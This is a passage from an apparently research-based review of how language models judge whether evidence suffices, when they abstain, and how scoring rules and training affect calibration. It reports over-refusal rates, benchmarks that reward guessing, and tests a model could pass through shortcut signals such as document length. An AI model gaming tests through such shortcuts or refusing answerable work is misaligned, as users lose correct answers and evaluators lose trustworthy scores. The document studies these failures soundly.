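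Models did worse when an explanation reached the right answer by bad reasoning. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 was right 8% of the time without help. Given a worked solution with faulty steps and a correct final answer, it was right 84% of the time and reported 99% confidence. It had apparently copied the answer without judging the reasoning. When the supplied solution led to a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 2%, but its confidence was still 93%. These are old models, and newer ones may well check the steps, but the experiment shows why a test should include bad arguments for true conclusions, since otherwise a model can score well by accepting whatever it reads.

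### When an official record contradicts the documents

Many organisations use one model to check another model's answers, and often supply a register or database to help. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests what happens when the register has gaps, using 48 technical internet standards that newer standards have replaced. In each test case, an answer cites the old standard after it was replaced, and the checking model should object. The checking model sees the titles, dates and summaries of both standards, and has to infer from these that one replaced the other.

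The researchers then added a line from a register that omitted half the replacements. For those 24 standards, the register wrongly listed the old document as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each model caught.

| Model | Documents only | Register says "in force" | Register says "no replacement recorded" | Register labelled an unverified note | Warning that register is incomplete |
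| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four models caught fewer errors with the register than without it, and they usually passed the outdated answer without comment. Shah and colleagues accept that trusting the register was defensible, since the prompt gave no sign that it had gaps. The results in the middle column, where the register's statement was true, are harder to defend. A register that omits half of all replacements lists no replacement for half of the replaced documents and for all of the current ones. The lack of a listing therefore has a likelihood ratio of one half, which should rarely outweigh two documents that point clearly to a replacement.

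Labelling the register as unverified, or warning about its gaps, restored most of the lost catches in three models but also brought back their false alarms. The test included 48 older standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced, and the register was right about all of them. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to eight of these when it had only the documents, to none when it had the register, and to ten when the register was labelled "unverified". A model that weighed the register against the documents might have avoided some of these false alarms, but GPT-5.5 seems to have switched from trusting the register to trusting the documents.

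In an earlier trial, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations. When the researchers changed the date in the question to one before the replacement existed, so that the same citation was correct, the model still objected to 43 of the 48. It could not tell the two cases apart and was objecting to old documents in general, which only the matched pairs revealed.

The same problem could arise in the audit. If the company keeps a register of declared relatives and the employee's name is missing from it, the assistant may conclude that she hid the relationship. The more often staff forget to record declarations, the weaker the missing entry is as evidence.

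### What constructed cases leave out

Chance variation was small in Zhang and colleagues' experiment: the three Qwen models changed at most 1.4% of their answers when asked identical questions again. But as with mock juries, the size of an effect may not carry over to other material. In 80 scenarios with more natural wording, the effect of independence on Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 55.0 points to 32.1, while the effect of track records on GPT-5.4 rose from 6.3 to 16.2. The researchers wrote those scenarios too, and real files probably differ from them much more than the original questions did.

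Constructed text also states how often each observer was right and which messages relay the same record, facts an investigator would normally have to establish. Few real files include either, and a statement about where a report came from may itself be false. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give a message even when nothing confirms the claim.

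Copies can be hard to recognise as well. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 news articles with software that compares wording, and it matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. When they had models reword 200 articles, the software matched none of the new versions to the originals. In the invoice file, the minutes and the memo to the auditors may paraphrase the clerk's remark without mentioning him. A model that reacts correctly to independence when the text states it would still have to work out that all these documents go back to one person.

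## Whether models recognise that the evidence is insufficient

Most of the models in the previous experiments had to choose between two answers, but automated fact-checking routinely gives models more options. The model receives a claim and a packet of evidence, and returns one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. Much of the research uses AVeriTeC, a public collection of claims that professional fact-checkers investigated. For each claim, annotators added questions, answers from web sources and one of the four verdicts.

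The last two verdicts only roughly match a court's "not proved". Because of the burden of proof, "not enough evidence" on a point means "not proved", but a court has to weigh conflicting evidence. If a bystander with a clear view says that a traffic light was red, and a passenger who was reading says that it was green, a civil jury may well find that it was red, though the same statements could leave a criminal charge unproved. The four verdicts come without a standard of proof, so they do not define how much evidence is "enough", or how one-sided conflicting evidence must be before a model may pick a side.

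### Picking a side when the evidence conflicts

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled "conflicting" and 35 labelled "not enough evidence". The models received the annotators' own evidence, so a poor search could not explain their mistakes. The instructions strongly favoured the "conflicting" verdict. They described four situations that call for it, told the models not to label such cases "refuted", and gave three worked examples, all ending in "conflicting". Xu also tried a shorter version of the instructions that defined each verdict in one line.

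| Model | Picked a side, conflicting evidence | Same, brief instructions | Picked a side, not enough evidence | Right on one-sided claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 9% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 20% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 29% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 20% | 68% |

The detailed instructions helped a great deal, but they also had a drawback. Xu describes it inconsistently, but the figures suggest that the detailed version raised the share of one-sided claims wrongly called conflicting from 0% to 9% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 3% to 18% for Mistral Small 4. Small differences between models mean little here, because gpt-oss-120b's verdict changed on 22% of claims when a different provider ran it with the same instructions.

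Two of the models could often identify conflicts they had ignored in their verdicts. In a separate conversation, Xu asked the models only whether the evidence contained both real support and real refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims they had judged correctly, they found both in only 8% and 12% of cases, respectively. The test did not work for the other two models, which often missed conflicts they had reported earlier.

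Xu also had the models list the evidence for and against each claim, then give a verdict with the list available. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 conflicting claims, even though its own list included evidence for the other side in 18 of them. The same was true of 23 of 33 claims for Claude Sonnet 5, 27 of 58 for gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 37 for Mistral Small 4. Similarly, the Qwen models in the cabinet scenarios named the more reliable observer and then ignored his record.

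A verdict can be right even when some evidence points the other way. Juries convict defendants who have called witnesses, and a model that answered "conflicting" whenever both sides had evidence could never decide a contested case. One of Xu's examples is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%. The example is labelled "conflicting", but many readers would agree with the panel because the claim seems to be about ordinary wearers. The models clearly failed to follow the instructions, which required "conflicting" whenever evidence both supported and refuted the same part of a claim, but it is less clear that they judged the evidence badly.

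People also find the label hard to apply. When two reviewers used the same written guide on 20 claims, one thought three should stay "conflicting" and the other thought two should, with no claims in common. Xu therefore treats all the rates as rates of disagreement with the dataset's labels, which nobody has independently confirmed.

### Remedies that cost correct verdicts

Xu tried several remedies on the older panel, which consisted of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini.

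| How the panel decides | Picked a side, conflicting evidence | Right on one-sided claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote, with no "conflicting" option | 89% | 95% |
| Majority vote, with the option | 19% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any one model says so | 10% | 67% |
| Pick a side only at 90% average confidence or more | 11% | 65% |
| A separate check of each part of the claim can veto a side | 10% | 65% |

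Every remedy that made the panel pick a side less often on conflicting claims also made it miss more one-sided claims. The confidence threshold worked poorly because the panel was almost as confident when it wrongly picked a side (90% on average) as when it rightly did so (93%). In 13 of 27 cases where the panel wrongly picked a side, the majority had outvoted a member who correctly declined to. Letting one member block the verdict, as a single juror can block a conviction in an American criminal trial, prevented those errors but also blocked many correct verdicts.

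Listing the evidence first had mixed results in the four newer models. GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims but called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. Claude Sonnet 5 improved somewhat, and Mistral Small 4 did not. Only gpt-oss-120b clearly improved, picking a side on 14 fewer conflicting claims without calling more one-sided claims conflicting.

### Relevant evidence and sufficient evidence

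Evidence can also be insufficient because a necessary fact is missing, even if every passage is on topic. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) illustrates this with the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his birth year as 1969. Together they are sufficient, meaning they contain everything needed to work out the answer. If a passage about an award for *Parasite* replaces the one with the birth year, the evidence is still relevant but no longer sufficient.

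American courts also treat relevance and sufficiency as separate questions. The shared surname and the round sums in the invoice file are relevant to fraud but not sufficient to prove it.

Search software ranks documents by relevance and returns the best matches even when none contains the answer. The model that reads them then has to recognise that the answer is missing. Chen and colleagues gave 12 models 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones, and told them to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The table shows six of the models. The last column gives d′, calculated from the two rates. This is the measure of discrimination used in the juror experiments, with answering in place of convicting.

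| Model | Answered on insufficient evidence | Refused on sufficient evidence | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 49% | 12% | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 | 40% | 18% | 1.2 |
| Zephyr-7B | 83% | 3% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41% | 27% | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54% | 30% | 0.4 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99% | 0.3% | 0.3 |

Qwen3-14B answered without enough evidence far less often than Zephyr-7B, but it also refused nine times as many questions that it could have answered. It was no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. None of these models has more than 32 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

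### Tests that a system can pass without reading

Researchers usually have to construct examples of insufficient evidence, and doing so can leave signals that reveal the answer. If they delete a passage from a packet of evidence, for example, the packet gets shorter, so a program that only counts passages can do well. Chen and colleagues audited six datasets for such signals. They paired sufficient packets with insufficient ones and measured how often a simple rule scored the sufficient packet higher, which guessing would do half the time.

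| What the rule uses | Dataset | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of passages | IIRC | 89% |
| Lowest share of the question's distinctive words in any passage | HotpotQA | 94% |
| Share of the question's words in the passage | SQuAD 2.0, with unrelated questions | 99% |
| The same | SQuAD 2.0, with unanswerable questions written for the passage | 57% |
| The question alone, without any evidence | IIRC | 69% |

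None of these rules checks whether the passages answer the question. The word-matching rule did well on HotpotQA because the replacement passages came from other questions. A typical replacement covered 5% of the question's distinctive words, weighted by rarity, while the passage it replaced covered 45%. In the two SQuAD rows, word matching nearly solves the test when the unanswerable questions are about something else, but it is little better than guessing when people write questions that sound as though the passage should answer them.

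Repairing a test can remove one signal and leave another. Chen and colleagues added the same 20 passages to both sides of every HotpotQA pair, which reduced the word-matching rule's success rate to 51%. A simple classifier that saw the passages without the question still succeeded 74% of the time. A test for an auditing assistant could easily have the same flaw. If the files that prove fraud are all longer than those that do not, a model could score well by judging their length.

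Chen and colleagues also built a small program, RINSE, that scores sufficiency before any model writes an answer. It checks whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage seems to contain an answer, and whether a small language model that reads the passages together treats them as sufficient. RINSE ranked 84% of pairs of packets correctly on average, compared with 78% for OpenAI's commercial model GPT-6 Luna. The comparison favours RINSE somewhat, because GPT-6 Luna could only answer yes or no and received half credit when it gave both packets the same answer.

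Ranking pairs well does not guarantee good decisions. When RINSE was used to decide whether the 12 models should answer, the average rate of answering on insufficient evidence fell from 64% to 51%, but the rate on sufficient evidence also fell, from 86% to 78%. Calculated from these averages, d′ stays at about 0.7, so RINSE mostly made the systems answer less often, whether or not the evidence was sufficient.

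### Deciding with the evidence removed

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested models on 300 AVeriTeC claims, giving each claim twice with a different packet of passages each time. One packet held the annotators' evidence mixed with passages about other claims. The other was the same size but held only passages about other claims, chosen because they shared words with the claim being checked. The table compares two Qwen 3.5 models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. A model "decided" if it gave any verdict except "not enough evidence".

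| | 9B model | 27B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decided, with the evidence | 203 | 146 |
| Decided, without the evidence | 43 | 21 |
| Verdicts matching the label, with the evidence | 186 | 156 |
| d′ for deciding, calculated from the first two rows | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The larger model held back more than the smaller one both with and without proper evidence. It decided half as often without the evidence, but this does not by itself show better judgment, because with the evidence it recognised only 44 of the 105 supported claims, against 72 for the smaller model. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that the models did not separate the two situations and differed only in how readily they decided. The nearly equal d′ values support the claim that they differed only in readiness, but the claim that they did not separate the situations is too strong, since both models decided far more often with the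 evidence than without it.

One claim named two men and said they received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described two people who each got eight months for throwing bacon at a man, but did not name them. The smaller model answered "supported", as the annotators did, while the larger one answered "not enough evidence" because nothing linked the names to the event. The smaller model is probably right that it was the same event, but when a claim accuses a named person, an auditor should require evidence linking that person to the event, as the larger model did.

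Many of the verdicts given without evidence were correct, matching the label in 27 of the smaller model's 43 cases and 17 of the larger model's 21. The answers may have come from the models' training text, or one of the other passages may have happened to bear on the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore do not treat the counts of 43 and 21 as a clean error rate.

Whether a correct verdict from memory is a failure depends on the task. It is good enough for someone who only wants to know whether a famous quotation is genuine. But the instructions told the models to use only the supplied material, and a reader who checks the verdict against the packet will find nothing to support it. Similarly, American jurors may use everyday experience to interpret the evidence, but may not rely on private knowledge of the disputed facts, which neither side has had a chance to challenge. In the invoice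 file, a model that decides without evidence can only guess, because no training text covers what one supplier did for one company last March. Testers can also keep models from answering from memory by inventing the facts, as in NeoQA, one of Chen and colleagues' datasets, which uses fictional news.

Packets about other claims also make a fairly easy test. They keep the number of passages constant, but a model can abstain correctly just by detecting that the packet is off topic. Even so, one multi-step version of the procedure failed, in which one model proposed quotations and another checked them without being told what each was meant to show. It judged the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals "refuted" because of a passage about "a prank website called React 365". A harder test would remove only the decisive passage and keep the rest of the relevant evidence. The rates of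 14% and 7% could well be higher on such packets.

### Abstaining when the evidence is complete

In a companion study, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of unnecessary abstentions. The nine-billion-parameter model judged 293 claims from AVeriTeC and two sets based on Wikipedia. Software then checked each verdict and replaced it with "not enough evidence" if it broke certain rules. The system abstained on 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. For 33 of them, the packet contained all the annotators' evidence.

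The model itself had abstained in only 15 of the 33 cases. In the other 18 it had picked a side and a rule had changed its verdict to an abstention, which can't be seen from the final outputs alone. Eight of those changes came from a check on claims that report what somebody said, which looked for words such as "declared". The check blocked a correct verdict on the claim that "35% of revenue goes to states" because it matched "states" as a verb. In five more cases the model's written reasoning reached the right conclusion but its verdict field gave the opposite one. The software detected the contradiction but could only abstain.

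Pavlíček and colleagues suggest that, in the 15 abstentions that did come from the model, it applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did. Neither the instructions nor the labels stated a standard, so the model and the annotators could each have been consistent with their own. This interpretation is tentative because another language model, Claude, sorted the cases into types, and no person independently checked the sorting.

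The suggestion fits some cases better than others. The evidence described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the annotators took this to refute the claim that it is a horror film. The model did not, which is reasonable because a film can be both. In four cases the evidence traced a claim to a satirical or fake news site. The annotators marked the claim as refuted, while the model abstained because nothing in the packet dealt with the event itself. They differed over whether a story whose only source is such a site is false or only unproved. But four other abstentions involved a step, such as dividing one stated number by another to check a percentage, that a model should take under any standard of proof.

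Ten models from eight families also judged identical packets for the same claims. They each abstained on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims marked as supported or refuted, and at least seven of the ten abstained on the same 26 claims. This is consistent with the models sharing a stricter standard than the annotators, but the researchers did not check whether these packets were complete. The nine-billion-parameter model abstained least, so larger models again did not abstain less.

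The same small model made the opposite mistake when it had more to read. The two Wikipedia sets include 65 claims labelled "not enough evidence". The model got 49 of these right when it could search only a small store of selected passages, but 14 when it could search all of Wikipedia. Nearly all its errors with the full Wikipedia were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". The small store held nothing about the subjects of 39 of the claims, whereas Wikipedia has pages about all of them. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check the new verdicts against the pages, so some may be justified. But the pattern fits Chen and colleagues' distinction, since the model usually abstained when the passages were off topic and chose "supported" or "refuted" when they were relevant. An auditing assistant will nearly always have relevant passages, because almost every document in a company's files is about the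 company.

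## Training models to answer only when the evidence meets a stated standard

Models answer on insufficient evidence partly because the usual tests reward it. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

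Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they favour models that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers slightly more of them correctly than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

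### A penalty that matches Blackstone's ratio

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t with each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's chance of being correct is greater than the stated threshold. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

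At a threshold of 10/11, the penalty for a wrong answer is 10 points, which matches Blackstone's ratio. The legal formula assigns a loss of 10 to a false conviction, 1 to a false acquittal, and 0 to a correct verdict. Compared with acquitting, convicting a guilty person therefore gains 1 point and convicting an innocent one loses 10, the same scores a model gets for right and wrong answers.

Unlike a court, which has to return a verdict, a model may abstain. A juror who thinks guilt is 50% likely must acquit. A model asked whether a supplier committed fraud should answer "yes" if the probability of fraud is above 91%, "no" if it is below 9%, and abstain in between. In the invented invoice file, it would answer only when it found all five cues, which put the probability at 96%. With no cues, the probability of fraud is still 10%, just above the cutoff for answering "no".

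Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the threshold because a model cannot adjust to a penalty it has not been given. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9 points per wrong answer, they all scored below the zero they would have received for never answering.

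The same experiment shows how scoring affects which improvements developers adopt. The researchers had each model answer a question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. When scored on plain accuracy, this check lowered every model's score, including GPT-5's, which fell from 0.49 to 0.42. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

### Training with the threshold in the reward

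Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used this kind of scoring to train Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on trivia questions. Their reward is Kalai and colleagues' score multiplied by 1 − t. At a threshold of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15, an error loses 0.85 and abstaining earns nothing. They tried two approaches, the first of which was reinforcement learning:

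1. The model receives a question and a threshold of 60%, 75% or 90%.
2. It produces eight responses, each either a short answer or "IDK".
3. A program scores each response under the stated threshold.
4. Training makes a response more likely if it scored better than the average of the others, and less likely if it scored worse.

The second approach leaves the answering model unchanged. A separately trained copy, called a selector, reads the question and the proposed answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. The system shows the answer only if this estimate exceeds the threshold. The researchers trained the selector on 8,000 proposed answers marked right or wrong, then adjusted its estimates to match its accuracy on 500 other questions.

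They tested both approaches at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the reinforcement learning had not used. The table gives averages over the two thresholds on 2,000 new trivia questions. Its first two columns are calculated from the published rates. The confidence filter works like the selector but uses the untrained model's own estimate, adjusted in the same way.

| System | Correct answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Average score |
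| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.5 | 6.1 | 0.009 |
| Confidence filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 0.024 |
| Selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 0.042 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The selector gave about 11 more correct answers per 100 questions than the filter, without making more errors. Greater caution alone could not produce this result, so the selector must have been better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The automatic grader accepted only listed answers and marked some correct answers wrong, but the selector kept its advantage after a partial human review.

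Reinforcement learning removed most of the errors but also more than half of the correct answers. The trained model had mostly become more cautious, without learning to apply the standard it was given. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions it answered by only 2.0 percentage points. The reduction was 2.2 points for a version that saw the same thresholds but always received rewards based on 75%. For the selector, the same increase reduced the share from about 41% to 21%.

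Step 4 may partly explain the weak result. If all eight responses are answers, a right answer scores exactly one point more than a wrong one at any threshold. Raising the threshold lowers every score by the same amount, and comparing each score with the average cancels the change. The stated threshold therefore affects the training only when at least one of the eight responses is an abstention. Terven and colleagues do not claim that this caused the weak result, but it is a reason to give a model some practice at abstaining before this kind of training.

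Penalising errors still helped a great deal. An earlier experiment also included models trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under the threshold scoring rule, the Qwen3-14B version trained on this plain reward scored 0.167 points lower on trivia questions than the version trained with penalties.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also learn to state a probability and leave the threshold to whoever uses the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model give its confidence with each answer and reward it as follows:

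reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, a model scores 0.64 on average by reporting 80% confidence, 0.60 by reporting 100%, and 0.55 by reporting 50%. When the chance of being right is p, a model that reports p scores p² on average. This rises with p, so the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

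*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty needs an upper limit. A common alternative, the logarithmic penalty, can grow without limit when the model is confident and wrong. Damani and colleagues tried both versions on a simple prediction task. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. Its confidence was perfectly calibrated, but none of its answers were right. With the squared penalty, the model was right 34% of the time and its confidence was off by an average of about two percentage points, so a test of calibration alone would have ranked it below the model that was never right.

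A user could apply different standards of proof to such a model without retraining it. But the reward does not depend on where the confidence comes from, so a model that has memorized the answer may assign it high confidence even when the file it was given does not prove it.

### Learning which evidence makes the difference

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, train a model to judge its evidence before it answers. Their method, SuffiCE, has three steps:

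1. The researchers prepare several versions of each problem, which share a question and a correct answer but contain different pieces of the evidence.
2. An unchanged model answers each version ten times, and the share of correct answers is its success rate for that version.
3. A copy of the model reads each version and chooses between answering now and seeking more information. Training adjusts the probability it gives to answering now until it matches the success rate.

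In one medical case, a two-day-old boy has a swollen abdomen and is vomiting bile. An X-ray shows that his bowel is blocked, which several diseases could cause. A biopsy then finds that nerve cells are missing, which confirms Hirschsprung disease. The table shows the probability that a model with nine billion parameters assigned to this diagnosis.

| Evidence shown | Correct answers out of ten | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
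| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 2 | 96% | 50% |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 100% | 97% |

After training, the model was still too confident without the biopsy, but it no longer treated a suggestive X-ray as decisive. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in questions that require three linked facts. With only the first two facts, the model succeeded 6% of the time. Its confidence was 71% before training and 16% afterwards.

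In tests of four models on two medical datasets and one set of multi-step questions, SuffiCE reduced the average squared error of the confidence estimates by 20% to 60%. It also did better than rescaling the original estimates. Training only on versions of the problems with complete evidence worked less well, even with the same number of training steps. Apparently, a model has to be trained on the same problem with and without the decisive evidence to learn to tell the two cases apart.

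High standards would still rule out many answers. On the 10% of questions where SuffiCE was most confident, 99% of answers to medical exam questions were correct, but only 69% of answers to multi-step questions were, which is well below Blackstone's threshold.

SuffiCE also defines sufficiency differently from the law. Li and colleagues call evidence sufficient if the model reaches the right answer with it, even if the model filled a gap from memory. A court would ask whether the evidence itself proves the claim. An assistant that correctly guessed which employees were dishonest would have a high success rate, but its files would still not justify the accusations.

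### Whether models act on their confidence

A well-calibrated estimate is of little use if the model ignores it when deciding whether to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and gain 1 for a correct one. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models still answered nearly every question, and telling them to use their confidence made almost no difference.

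The researchers then applied the correct rule to the confidence the models had stated. The table shows scores on very hard expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and scaled by the size of the penalty. A model that always abstained would score zero.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score with the rule applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
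| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | 0.00 |

The models had useful information about their own uncertainty but did not use it. They were also overconfident, so even with the rule applied, no score rose above zero.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion using older models. They first measured each model's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted its abstentions much better than question difficulty did. To test whether confidence causes abstention, they calculated how Gemma 3 27B's internal activity differed between confident and unsure answers, then added or subtracted this difference while the model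 worked on new questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% to 7.0%, depending on the direction and strength of the intervention.

GPT-4o also abstained more often when the researchers raised a threshold stated in the prompt, but it did not apply the threshold literally. On questions where it was 80% confident, it abstained about half the time when the stated threshold was only 46%. Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers reworded the prompt.

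The two studies are compatible if confidence influences the decision to abstain but models do not reliably convert a penalty into a threshold. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold, while Wang and colleagues' models had to calculate it from the penalty. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kalai and colleagues saw similar results whether they described the penalty for an error or the credit for abstaining. Question difficulty and the choice of models may also matter.

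A model that acts on its confidence can still make poor decisions. GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of the questions and was right on only 69.1% of the rest. Assuming its answers would otherwise have been the same, it would have answered about 60% of the declined questions correctly.

Stronger problem-solving does not reliably fix this. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which a model should refuse because information is missing or a premise is false. Each question has its own penalty for a wrong answer, so a wrong drug dose can be penalized more than a wrong algebra answer. Language models estimated how large each penalty should be by comparing questions, and their ranking agreed fairly well with that of 25 people (a correlation of 0.71).

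GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, the most of any model, but refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% correctly and refused 92% of those it should have, which gave it the best overall score. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Luna's correct answers from 61% to 77% but lowered its correct refusals from 79% to 63%.

A reminder that refusing was allowed improved the overall scores of all four models tested with different prompts. Telling them to assess the risk of each question before answering had inconsistent effects. These models were poor at working out the stakes themselves, which is another reason for people to set an auditing assistant's standard of proof.

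### How many examples a high threshold needs

A stricter standard can also require more training data. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, studies how many labelled examples a learner needs to come close to a perfect score under Kalai and colleagues' rule. The analysis covers yes-or-no rules and assumes that every label is correct. For a learner that never abstains, the number grows in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − t), so it needs about five and a half times as many examples at Blackstone's threshold as at 50%.

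At thresholds up to 50%, abstaining does not reduce this number. Above 50%, the saving depends on the kind of rule:

- **A single cut-off.** Suppose payments above some unknown amount need approval. The examples narrow the cut-off to a gap between two amounts, and the learner can abstain inside the gap. This removes most of the extra cost of a high threshold.
- **Several required features.** The elements of a crime are a rule of this kind. When there are many candidate features, abstaining saves a factor that grows only with the logarithm of 1 ÷ (1 − t).
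- **Weighing several measurements against each other.** With enough data, abstaining saves no more than a constant factor, however high the threshold is.

Jiang's result suggests that a training set large enough for the civil standard may be too small for the criminal one, especially if guilt depends on many facts at once. It can't be used to work out how many case files a language model would need, because the model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning.

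### A proposal for training on legal cases

These methods could be combined with legal standards. The following is a proposal, not a tested method.

Each training item would contain a file of evidence, a claim, a standard of proof and a statement of which side must prove the claim. The model would answer "proved" or "not proved" and give a probability. If it answered "not proved", it would also name the missing fact. As in SuffiCE, each case would appear in several versions. One version of the invoice file might contain only the shared surname, while another adds bank records showing that the supplier's payments went to the employee. Some versions would appear under two standards that call for different verdicts, so that the model could not do well by ignoring the standard.

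The penalty for a wrong "proved" would depend on the standard. Kagehiro and Stanton's numbers for the three American standards, 51%, 71% and 91%, correspond to penalties of about 1, 2.4 and 10 points.

Lawyers would label each version by whether its evidence requires the finding, permits it or cannot support it. Versions where reasonable jurors could disagree would not count towards the reward. Convictions that appeal courts reversed for insufficient evidence could supply some of the "not proved" labels.

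It might seem simpler to reward the model for finding out who was really guilty, but that could teach it to rely on cues. Suppose the training files come mostly from reported frauds, and 95% of those with a shared surname involve real fraud. Even with a penalty of 10, an accusation based on the surname alone would earn an average of

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45

The model would learn to accuse people because of their surnames, despite the penalty. If the label instead depends on whether the file proves fraud, the model loses 10 points for each of these accusations, even if it happens to be true.

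A weakness of labels based on proof is that they depend on the judgment of the lawyers who write them. The files could also contain accidental signals, such as the strained details that revealed which defendants were innocent in Jeong and Lee's rewritten cases. Matched versions would reduce this risk but not remove it.

### Would the training carry over to other work?

The proposal is useful outside court only if what a model learns from legal cases carries over to other files, such as audits and accident reports. Terven and colleagues tested their selector on a second set of factual questions without readjusting it. At a threshold of 65%, only 54% of the answers it showed were right, and at 85%, 66% were. Its average score was slightly below zero, so always abstaining would have been better.

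The selector's ability to rank answers carried over to the new set much better than its ability to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Given one right and one wrong answer from that set, it rated the right one higher 79% of the time, compared with 65% for the untrained model.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained on one medical dataset and tested on the other. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that the model is more confident before a right answer than before a wrong one. "Error" is the average squared error of its confidence, so lower is better.

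| Test | Measure | No training | Trained on the other dataset | Trained on the same dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam cases | Ranking | 75% | 78% | 82% |
| Exam cases | Error | 0.268 | 0.189 | 0.107 |
| Hospital admissions | Ranking | 69% | 75% | 82% |
| Hospital admissions | Error | 0.124 | 0.167 | 0.098 |

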